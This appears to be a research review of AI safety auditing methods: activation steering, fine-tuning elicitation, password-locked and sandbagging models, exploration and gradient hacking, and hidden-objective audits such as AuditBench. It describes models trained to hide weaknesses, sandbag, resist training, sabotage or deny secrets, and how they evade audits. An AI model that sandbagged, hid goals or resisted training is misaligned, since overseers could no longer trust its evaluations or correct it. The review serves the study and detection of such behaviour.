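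Suppose a change of length 19 lowers an answer's rating from 2.0 to 0.5. The score is the drop in rating divided by the natural logarithm of one plus the length, which gives $1.5/\ln 20 \approx 1.5/3.0 = 0.5$. If the same change lowers a sturdier model's rating only to 1.7, that model scores $0.3/3.0 = 0.1$. If the weaker model had needed a change twice as long to lose the same 1.5 points, its score would be $1.5/\ln 39 \approx 1.5/3.66 \approx 0.41$, which is less than a fifth lower. For large changes, the score therefore depends much more on how much safety the model lost than on the size of the change.

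For very small changes the opposite holds, because the denominator is close to zero. This probably explains some very high scores at the embedding, where the model has only looked up its tokens. The dissociated Llama scored 25.4 there and the dissociated Qwen 20.5, while Gemma stayed below 1. Jiang and colleagues dismiss these scores as a product of embedding scale and compare scores only between versions of the same model.

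In the main comparison, each activation value could change by at most 0.1% of the largest value for that request. At the middle layer, the dissociated models scored 2.5 times as high as the original for Gemma, 3.1 times for Llama (0.71 against 0.23) and 2.8 times for Qwen (0.22 against 0.08). With 24 requests per model, the difference was clear for Gemma and Llama. For Qwen, the 95% interval for the typical difference ran from −0.10 to 0.22, so the higher score could be due to chance.

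A low score can also mislead. In Qwen's last layer the LVS was zero, yet a separate judge found harmful compliance on 25% of requests. A median stays at zero when the change makes fewer than half of the answers worse, which may explain the zero here. An auditor looking for rare failures would need the full spread of scores.

### Searched perturbations and fine-tuning

A real auditor would not know the vector used in training. Jiang and colleagues therefore used gradients to search for a separate perturbation for each of 100 harmful requests, without being given the vector's direction. They applied each perturbation at the middle layer and let it be as large as the training vector, about 6% of the normal activity. As a control, they added random perturbations under the same size limit.

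They also fine-tuned every model on harmful examples and recorded its onset speed, the first step at which compliance reached 80%:

$$t_{0.8} = \min\{t : \text{compliance after step } t \ge 0.8\}$$

They ran this test once with examples from the collection used to build the dissociated models and once with an unrelated collection. The fine-tuning results in the table are averages over three runs. The steering column shows the highest compliance at any layer, measured on 24 requests.

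| Model | Searched perturbation | Random perturbation | Steering at 6% | Steps to 80%, same collection | Steps to 80%, unrelated collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 3% | 1% | 0% | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemma, dissociated | 54% | 0% | 96% | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Llama, original | 9% | 5% | 8% | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama, dissociated | 86% | 1% | 88% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, original | 48% | 12% | 21% | 25.0 | 18.3 |
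| Qwen, dissociated | 82% | 7% | 96% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Every dissociated model complied far more often under the search than its original did, and random changes produced compliance rates of at most 12%. The search still fell well short of the known vector on the dissociated Gemma, producing compliance on 54% of requests, compared with 96% for the vector on a smaller set. That vector worked only at layer 13 on Gemma, so an auditor who tried every fourth layer could have missed it.

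The search results are hard to interpret without the original model for comparison. Ordinary Qwen complied with 48% of requests, nearly as many as the dissociated Gemma. An auditor given only one of these models could not tell from its figure whether it had been built to fail. In practice, auditors rarely have a matching model that everyone agrees is safe.

Fine-tuning also distinguished the dissociated models from their originals. The researchers checked compliance only every five steps, so a model with a result of 5 may have broken earlier. Although the dissociated models started with lower compliance than their originals, they broke first when fine-tuned on the unrelated examples, by about 7 steps for Gemma and Llama and 13 for Qwen.

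The unrelated collection rules out the possibility that the models were only repeating examples from their earlier training, but it does not remove all the effects of that training. The dissociated models had already been trained to write thousands of compliant answers with the vector in place, so they may have had less left to learn from fine-tuning.

The difference in speed matters little to an attacker who holds the weights. At four examples per step, five steps use 20 examples and 25 steps use 100, and either is a trivial amount of data. Onset speed is more useful to an auditor, who can use it to distinguish two models that look equally safe in prompt tests.

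### A prompt attack that also worked

The strings that GCG found for Llama worked on 52% of requests to the dissociated version and 16% of requests to the original. These strings change only the prompt, so the result limits the claim that only an intervention reveals the weakness. Jiang and colleagues did not run the attack on Gemma or Qwen.

The difference also fits the results of the simple jailbreaks, where the dissociated Llama complied with five prompts and the original with none. Neither sample is large, but together they suggest that the dissociated Llama is easier to jailbreak. Training a model to comply after a small push at a middle layer might well have this effect, since some prompts will happen to push its activations in a similar direction. It is unknown whether the same is true of Gemma and Qwen.

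Jiang and colleagues conclude that a safety audit must intervene on the model as well as observe it. The Llama result supports a slightly weaker claim, because an auditor who could compute gradients but not change weights or activations would still have found a clear difference between the two versions. An auditor with only a chat window and a handful of standard jailbreaks might have noticed a hint of it.

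### Looking for the same weakness in released models

The dissociated models show that a model can pass this set of tests and still not resist small internal changes. They do not show whether, or how often, ordinary safety training produces such models, whether larger models could have the same flaw, or whether every possible static test would miss it.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in four released models with safety training: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B hardened by representation rerouting. They also tested Dolphin, a Llama 3 model its makers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals. None of these models came with a harmful copy, so the researchers steered each one away from refusal along its own refusal direction. They gave each model 60 harmful requests.

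| Released model | No change | Searched perturbation | Random control | Steering at 6% | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Among the four models with safety training, only Qwen2.5 7B responded differently to steering than to a random push. It complied with 16 of the 60 requests under steering and 8 under the random push. The outcomes differed on eight requests, and the model complied with all eight only under steering, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time ($p = 0.008$). At twice the strength, the outcomes differed on eleven requests, all in the same direction. The searched perturbation had no clear effect on this model. Its shift under steering was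 far smaller than the near-total switch in the dissociated models, and it already complied with 15% of requests without any intervention. Dolphin complied with most requests under every condition, so it had little hidden weakness to reveal.

These results are some evidence that ordinary safety training does not commonly leave models in a dissociated state. But the researchers tested only four models and estimated each refusal direction from only 16 harmless and 60 harmful prompts. They also tested only one kind of small push at one layer. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals in many released chat models by removing the refusal direction at every layer, so a model that withstands this push can still fail under a different intervention.

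*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes the traces in its model organisms to overfitting on narrow training data, and warns that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that went through broader training. The dissociated models were trained on more varied data, but that training targeted one known vector at one known layer. A search that finds this weakness may do worse on a flaw that arose by accident and doesn't correspond to a single direction.

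The existence proof applies more directly to deliberate deception. The recipe needed only a few thousand examples and models that anyone can download. A developer or saboteur could use much the same steps to build a model that passes an agreed set of prompt tests and probes but fails under an intervention only they know about. The low rate in released models offers little reassurance to an auditor who has to consider that possibility, because nobody had set out to build those models that way.

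## Whether an intervention reveals a behaviour or creates it

Jiang and colleagues knew that their dissociated models had a hidden weakness, because they had trained it in. An auditor who steers or fine-tunes an ordinary model doesn't know in advance whether it has one. A large enough change to a network's internals can make it write almost anything, so a successful intervention may have produced the behaviour itself.

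### Forcing a fixed answer

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate by changing activations. Each test paired a random context with a random string of target tokens. Fort then used gradients to search for a change to the activations of the first few tokens that would make the model write exactly that string. In Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, changing the activations of a single token could dictate about 119 tokens of output. Because the targets were random, the intervention must have created these outputs rather than revealed behaviour the model already had.

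Control weakens when the same change has to work in many contexts. Fort found that the longest string an attacker can dictate is roughly

$$t_{\max} = \kappa \, \frac{f a}{n},$$

where $a$ is the number of tokens whose activations change, $f$ is the share of each activation vector that the attacker uses, $n$ is the number of contexts and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model. With $\kappa = 119$ and one token under attack, a change that must serve eight contexts can dictate about 15 tokens in each. Fort tested no more than eight, but if the rule held for 100, the attacker would control about one token per context.

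This is why universal attacks, which apply one change to every request, give better evidence than attacks tailored to each request. Arditi and colleagues removed the same refusal direction for every instruction. A single direction cannot contain the details of 100 different harmful answers, so those details must come from the model. One token of control may still be enough to replace a refusal with "Sure", and Qi and colleagues showed how much can follow from that opening. A universal attack can therefore force the decision to answer while the model supplies the content. An auditor studying refusals can still learn from this how little outside control it takes to overturn one.

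Jiang and colleagues' search is more open to the objection because it found a separate perturbation for each request. Their result is still meaningful because the search tightly limited the size of the perturbations and mostly failed on the original Gemma and Llama.

Fort also compared attacks on activations with attacks on ordinary input. In a 70-million-parameter model, an attacker had to choose about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, but could dictate about 24 by controlling the activations of a single token. An activation vector holds far more bits than a token does, and once Fort allowed for that, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other in strength. Activation attacks seem to be stronger mainly because they put more information into the model, which suggests judging any intervention by how much information it carries.

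### States that no input produces

Steering may also work by moving a model into a state that no text would put it in. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt would reproduce exactly. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they can produce only finitely many activation vectors, which are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves the activations off these points, and the chance of landing exactly on another one is zero. The proof covers random vectors and those that researchers calculate by subtracting one average from another. An attacker could choose a vector that makes the activations match another prompt's at one token, but they would almost certainly not match at the next.

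Mishra and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same. The warning is sound, but the theorem does not show that prompts can't produce the same behaviour. It concerns exact matches between activations, and would apply even to steering too weak to change a single word of the output. Different activations can also lead to the same answer. The GCG strings that broke the dissociated Llama affected its answers in much the same way as steering, presumably without reproducing the steered activations.

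A more serious possibility is that the intervention activates what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or small circuit that can change behaviour but stays inactive on natural inputs. If steering produces compliance through such a pathway, the auditor has found a real property of the network, but it may not affect how the network responds to prompts. The distinction matters less for a model with published weights, because an attacker can also use the hidden pathway.

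### Steering in random directions

If any push of the same size makes a model comply, the direction an auditor chose isn't special. In the dissociated models, random pushes had little effect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random steering can have a much larger effect. They added random vectors to the activations of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models and tested them on 100 harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the prompt. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors, Llama 3 8B complied with 17% of requests and Qwen2.5 7B with 10%. The grader counted incoherent answers as safe, so they do not explain the increase. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version gives a lower range, from 1% to 13%.

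The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the vectors added to the model's activations. Jiang and colleagues used vectors about 6% as long as the normal activations. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as the activations, and got the 17% figure at the top of that range. Relative to the activations, that is more than 30 times the size Jiang and colleagues used. At that size, the random vector is larger than what the model itself computed at that layer.

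A rough calculation suggests that large random pushes don't work mainly by happening to point away from refusal. The activations of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically overlaps with any particular direction by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%. A random push twice as long as the activations therefore moves them along the refusal direction by only about 3% of their length. When Jiang and colleagues pushed the same model's activations directly away from refusal by about 6% of their length, compliance rose only from 3% to 8%. The two experiments differ in other ways, and activations are not spread evenly in all directions, so this is only weak evidence that large pushes disrupt refusal in some more general way.

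Overlap with the directions involved in refusal may matter more for steering vectors that represent a particular behaviour. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a standard method of building such vectors from contrasting examples. The vectors raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour they targeted. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the refusal directions. An auditor who steers a model towards an unrelated trait and sees more harmful answers may have weakened refusal by accident.

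Selecting random vectors by their effects can also produce an attack. Korznikov and colleagues took 20 random vectors that had each overcome the model's refusal of the same request and combined them into one. The combined vector raised compliance on requests not used in the selection. Random vectors are therefore a fair control only if the evaluator chooses them without looking at their effects.

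### Teaching a skill

Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because training examples contain information about the task. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training elicits a capability if it only makes a model more reliable at things already within its reach, and creates one if it extends that reach. We can't tell which has happened from a higher score or the type of training. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because it requires deciding how rare a behaviour can be and still count as within reach.

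Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference in bits. They point out that a hidden skill and a missing one can look identical before training. What differs is how much the model has to absorb from the examples. For each training example, they record how badly the model predicts the answer just before it learns from it. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

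$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose 100 training questions each have four possible answers, so a model that guesses has a loss of 2 bits per answer. If the skill was hidden, the loss might fall to 0.2 bits after four examples and stay there. The total loss above its final level is then $4 \times (2 - 0.2) = 7.2$ bits. If the model has to learn the subject gradually, its loss might average 1.1 bits over the 100 questions and end at 0.2, for a total of $100 \times (1.1 - 0.2) = 90$ bits. If the answers are random, there is nothing to learn, so the loss stays at 2 bits and the total is zero.

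A small total does not prove that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes reveal much of the rule behind the data, and Rosati and colleagues' toy model learned its whole task from scratch in one step. Some of the early improvement may also come from learning the answer format. The total also depends on the training method, so totals are comparable only between models trained with the same procedure.

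### Password-locked models

Experimenters can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a model that they know has the hidden skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model's poor answers to programming problems. The researchers used the score with the password as a measure of what the model could do, then tried to reach that score without it.

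On tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. A one-letter answer contains much less information for the model to learn from than a page of working, and it is easier to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself but often scored far lower than they did with the password. Adding more demonstrations did not close this gap. This is a problem for evaluators who suspect a model of hiding skills beyond those of anyone who could write the demonstrations.

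Training on demonstrations from one area often unlocked others. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered the rest, and when a model was locked on both mathematics and programming, demonstrations of one recovered the other. This usually worked even when each area had its own password, though results for multiple-choice subjects varied. Recovery across areas is good evidence that training revealed a skill the model already had, because worked mathematics problems teach little about programming. However, demonstrations from areas that had never been locked were not very effective.

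Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and at explaining errors in code. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely solved the problems, which left few correct answers to reward. A model locked to produce random tokens never gave a good answer, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward.

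The locks may have been unusually easy to open. Most came from a short round of fine-tuning on a finished model. In a toy task, tiny models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The password is also a simple rule, and the researchers had trained most of the strong models specifically for the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to elicit than one a model hides for other reasons.

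### The sandbagging game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. Real auditors would have to find out whether a model is sandbagging, that is, performing below its real ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried to do this. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two were password-locked and imitated a smaller model on some or most tests. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits meant to raise suspicion.

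In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and apply linear probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours, could fine-tune each model on up to 16 demonstrations per test, and classified two correctly. The table gives the blue team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

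| Model | What the red team had made | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B, sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B, sandbagging only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest model that sometimes switched language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest 8B model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

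To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and no more than 50% to each honest one, which probably encouraged it to overstate its confidence. The team did badly in the first phase, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", when Cedar was sandbagging. Cedar had learned to match the smaller model's token probabilities, so it made mistakes that an honest weak model might make. Prompting misled the team because many kinds of prompts, including irrelevant ones, raised the scores of honest models. The probes flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

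The team exposed Cedar's hidden performance by training it repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude, solving a problem from a test. Cedar's score on that test rose sharply. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking puzzles, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration from the right test thus recovered the full hidden performance of both models.

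But some of the improvement was probably new. Giving Oak its password raised its score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points. If that gain measures what Oak was holding back, well over half of the 35 points came from something else, such as better use of the tools. The method also favours large gains, because the team kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test.

Honest models improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the blue team still believed that Baobab was sandbagging. The team's small trusted reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Tic-tac-toe was the clearest case of a demonstration teaching a model. Most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

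Improvement on other tests did not reliably distinguish hidden skill from new skill, though the team had hoped it would. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of test, showed almost no such transfer. Transfer also appeared in the honest reference model, which gained as much on the reasoning test from a programming demonstration as from a demonstration of that test.

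After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights. Noise contains no information about a task, so a model cannot learn the task from it, but it might disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. The best score across noise levels averaged 9% above normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above normal where it was not. Taking the best of several noisy scores tends to produce some increase even in an honest model. The difference between the two increases was too small and inconsistent for the researchers to classify a single model with confidence.

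Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train every model on a correct demonstration and report the higher score, whether the model was sandbagging, poorly prompted or slightly improved by the training. But accusing a model or its developer of hiding something requires ruling out poor prompting and improvement from training, and nothing in the game did so reliably. The evidence comes from one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final game started from the same Llama model, so the scores do not give a general detection rate.

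### Models that might resist training

Password-locked models do not try to stay locked, but a more capable model might. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) sets out what each kind of test assumes. Prompting alone assumes that the model is not gaming the test. Reinforcement learning partly removes this assumption by rewarding good performance, but it can only reward answers the model gives. A model could avoid giving good answers, which Hubinger calls exploration hacking. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by providing the answers. It would fail only if the model could influence how training changes its weights, which is known as gradient hacking. Hubinger expects this to be so difficult that fine-tuning on good examples should remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability, unless they can edit their own weights or keep records of commitments between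 training steps.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested the weaker of these defences in *Exploration Hacking*. They trained versions of Qwen3 14B to underperform on particular tasks in biology and AI research, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the skills. Some versions recovered, but others kept performing poorly, including one that did so for more than 500 training steps on a programming task. When the researchers only instructed the same base model to underperform, it recovered within 100 steps.

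This can work because the usual training method has the model answer the same question several times, then strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the reward. Models that followed a fixed rule for underperforming resisted training better than models that varied their wrong answers, even when they followed the rule less reliably.

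Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples undid the resistance in about 10 to 100 steps. Jang and colleagues treat this as a basic check, because the examples showed the behaviour they wanted to recover. Evaluators often use reinforcement learning because they can't write such examples. The researchers had also trained the resistance into the models. Current leading models could reason about holding back during training when they had enough information about the training, but this is far from showing that they would succeed in holding back.

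An argument in the post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports Hubinger's view of supervised fine-tuning. Developers with full control over the weights and the training process have tried to make models resist fine-tuning, using methods such as TAR, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning still undid their work. A model trying to protect itself could influence only its own activations and outputs, so it should find resisting harder than the developers did. The argument depends on today's defences being close to the best possible, but they may improve, as noted in the post. It also applies only to supervised fine-tuning.

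Researchers disagree more about how often evaluators will have good examples to train on than about the mechanism. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), training will probably stop sandbagging easily in some domains but is unlikely to stop it in others.

Even with good examples, a fine-tuning test measures capability and, as Hubinger notes, reveals little about propensity.

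### Controls that make a gap interpretable

The experiments suggest several controls, most of which repeat an intervention where there should be little to reveal. For steering, the obvious control is a random vector of the same size, applied at the same layer and given the same number of attempts. If each random vector has an independent 2% chance of breaking the model's refusal of a given request, the chance that at least one of 100 will work is about 87%. A search that keeps the best of 100 directions should therefore be compared with the best of 100 random ones. A vector for an unrelated concept is a useful second control, because meaningful vectors can overlap with refusal by accident.

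For fine-tuning, the best comparison is a model known to lack the skill. Suppose the same training raises a suspect model's score from 30% to 70% and the comparison model's from 30% to 45%. The 25-point difference in their gains can be attributed to hidden skill only if both models learn equally fast. The blue team's reference model had 8 billion parameters, while the sandbagging models had 70 billion. A larger model may well learn more from one demonstration, in which case the subtraction would exaggerate the hidden skill. Models trained on filtered data are a fairer comparison because they can share everything else with the model under test, but developers rarely make them.

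Using few examples limits how much an evaluator can teach the model. But one example can still give away the answer to the whole test, as tic-tac-toe showed, so the test should use questions that the demonstration doesn't answer. Training on unrelated data, like the Wikipedia text that undid circuit breaking, is a stricter check, though it can miss a hidden skill, as it did when Oak trained on other tasks. Small gains also need caution, because the reference model in the game improved on reasoning after seeing a programming solution.

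Finally, the model has to remain fluent, because incoherent output can bias a result in either direction. A grader that counts every answer without a refusal as compliant will score gibberish as a successful attack. If the grader counts gibberish as safe, as Korznikov and colleagues' did, an intervention that is too strong will make a weak model look robust. A limit on lost general knowledge, like the one Hossain and colleagues set, is a reasonable minimum, but an evaluator should also check the quality of written answers.

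## Finding hidden goals and secrets with and without internal access

Auditors looking for a hidden goal may have no idea what it is, whereas auditors who suspect sandbagging at least know which skill to test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden goal. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, did not.

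This doesn't show that the weights made the difference, because the winning teams also had the training data. That data included synthetic documents about the biases, so a team could have learned about the objective by reading them, without looking inside the model. No team had only the weights or only the data, and the one losing team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

It is also unclear which tools led to the teams' success. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features that people can label. But the winning teams also searched the training data and attacked the model with prompts.

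Later attempts at the same game suggest that the training data mattered a lot. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. The company tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. AI Beat (2026) reports that auditors with this tool found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for other interpretability methods. These auditors did not have the training data. An AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised that to 42%.

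### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and internal tools more directly. They trained models to use specific knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed an instruction encoded in the prompt but would not reveal the instruction. A third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender but claimed not to know it.

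A small language model acted as the auditor, guessing the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of a given method. Two of the black-box methods used prefilling. In one, the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:". In the other, they had the model continue the user's side of the conversation instead of its own. The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to a middle layer to see which tokens score highest there.

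The table shows results when the user asked for the secret directly. Figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. For the hidden instruction, they are ratings out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Exchange and best internal tool | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
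| Exchange and prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Exchange and continued user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Exchange and a more random reply | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |

Continuing the user's turn beat every internal tool on all three secrets. The row for the best internal tool also overstates what an auditor could expect from these tools, because a different one scored highest on each secret. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features scored 87.0 on gender but only 26.3 on the hidden instruction. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to expect can't tell which tool to trust.

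The internal tools did better when the model was using its secret. To give an ordinary hint about its secret word, the model had to represent the word internally, and on these prompts the best internal tool raised correct guesses from 42% to 85%. The researchers did not try the black-box methods on these prompts. When someone asks for the secret directly, the model can refuse without representing the word, which leaves little trace of it in the activations.

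In their first draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported that internal tools worked best on the secret word. They had trained the model with that secret only on material related to the word, which left unusually clear traces in its activations. When they mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data, the internal tools lost their advantage.

Prefilling counts as black-box in this research because it involves only feeding in tokens and sampling more. Many commercial services do not let customers write the start of the model's reply, and even fewer let them sample the user's turn. Without those two methods, the best black-box result in the table is the last row, and internal tools do better on all three secrets, by 29 points for the hidden instruction and 27 for gender. Whether internal access helps therefore depends on an interface feature that a developer could enable without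 exposing any weights.

### AuditBench

Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did not in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour or by using KTO, a stronger method that also penalised confessions. They used all four combinations for each behaviour, which produced 56 models.

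The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Each configuration was run 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

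| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Continuing the user's turn with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, with no markers for user or assistant. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat, so these tools won mostly because of its broad search. Tool output, including the search results, did not count toward the agent's 25,000 tokens.

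The five white-box tools were honesty steering, a steering vector derived from prefilled confessions, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change with white-box tools |
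|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Imitation | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

The four changes almost cancel out, so white-box tools made no difference on average across all 56 models. Honesty steering is responsible for much of this result. The other four white-box tools average about 39%, a little better than chat.

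Black-box tools also struggled with the hardest models. On those trained with conversations and KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Much of text completion's lead comes from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. A model trained on documents about itself will readily write more of them, and there is no reason to expect a naturally acquired flaw to be as easy to elicit.

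The comparison probably understates what internal tools can do, because the autoencoders, logit lens and oracles read activations from 50 fixed, generic questions, while the helper models could write prompts about whatever the agent suspected. A preference for Russian interests may not show up in the activations while the model answers an unrelated question, just as the secret word was hard to read during a refusal.

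### Evidence that the agent does not use

Some tools surfaced good evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents never tried text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they used prefilling, they often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools misled the agents. Honesty steering produced false confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Agents with summaries identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with only chat.

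The hardest step was turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool worked well on a model that opposed AI regulation. Its features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent's successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. On that model, activation oracles still did better, with 14 successes, and prefilling with a helper reached 15.

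Purely behavioural audits lose evidence in the same way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a light version of Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a human auditor sorted all five models correctly within two hours. On its own, the agent flagged only one of the saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear sabotage by the other two, which it usually recorded in its notes on individual transcripts but left out of its overall report. The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide, so the test shows only that prompting can catch a model that makes no effort to avoid detection.

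### What a negative gap means

In AuditBench, the best black-box tool beat the white-box ones, so the measured gap is negative. The true gap cannot be negative, because all three winning techniques also work on a downloaded model, often more easily than through a commercial interface. The result is therefore evidence against the internal tools tested and the agent that used them, not against access to the weights.

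Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give the point a mathematical form. Suppose an auditor has seen some of a model's decisions, $D$, and its explanation of them, $V$, and has to predict its decision $Y$ on a new input $X$. Let $T$ be the output of an internal tool and $A^*$ the accuracy of the best possible predictor. Then

$$0 \le A^*(D,V,T) - A^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; T \mid D, V, X)},$$

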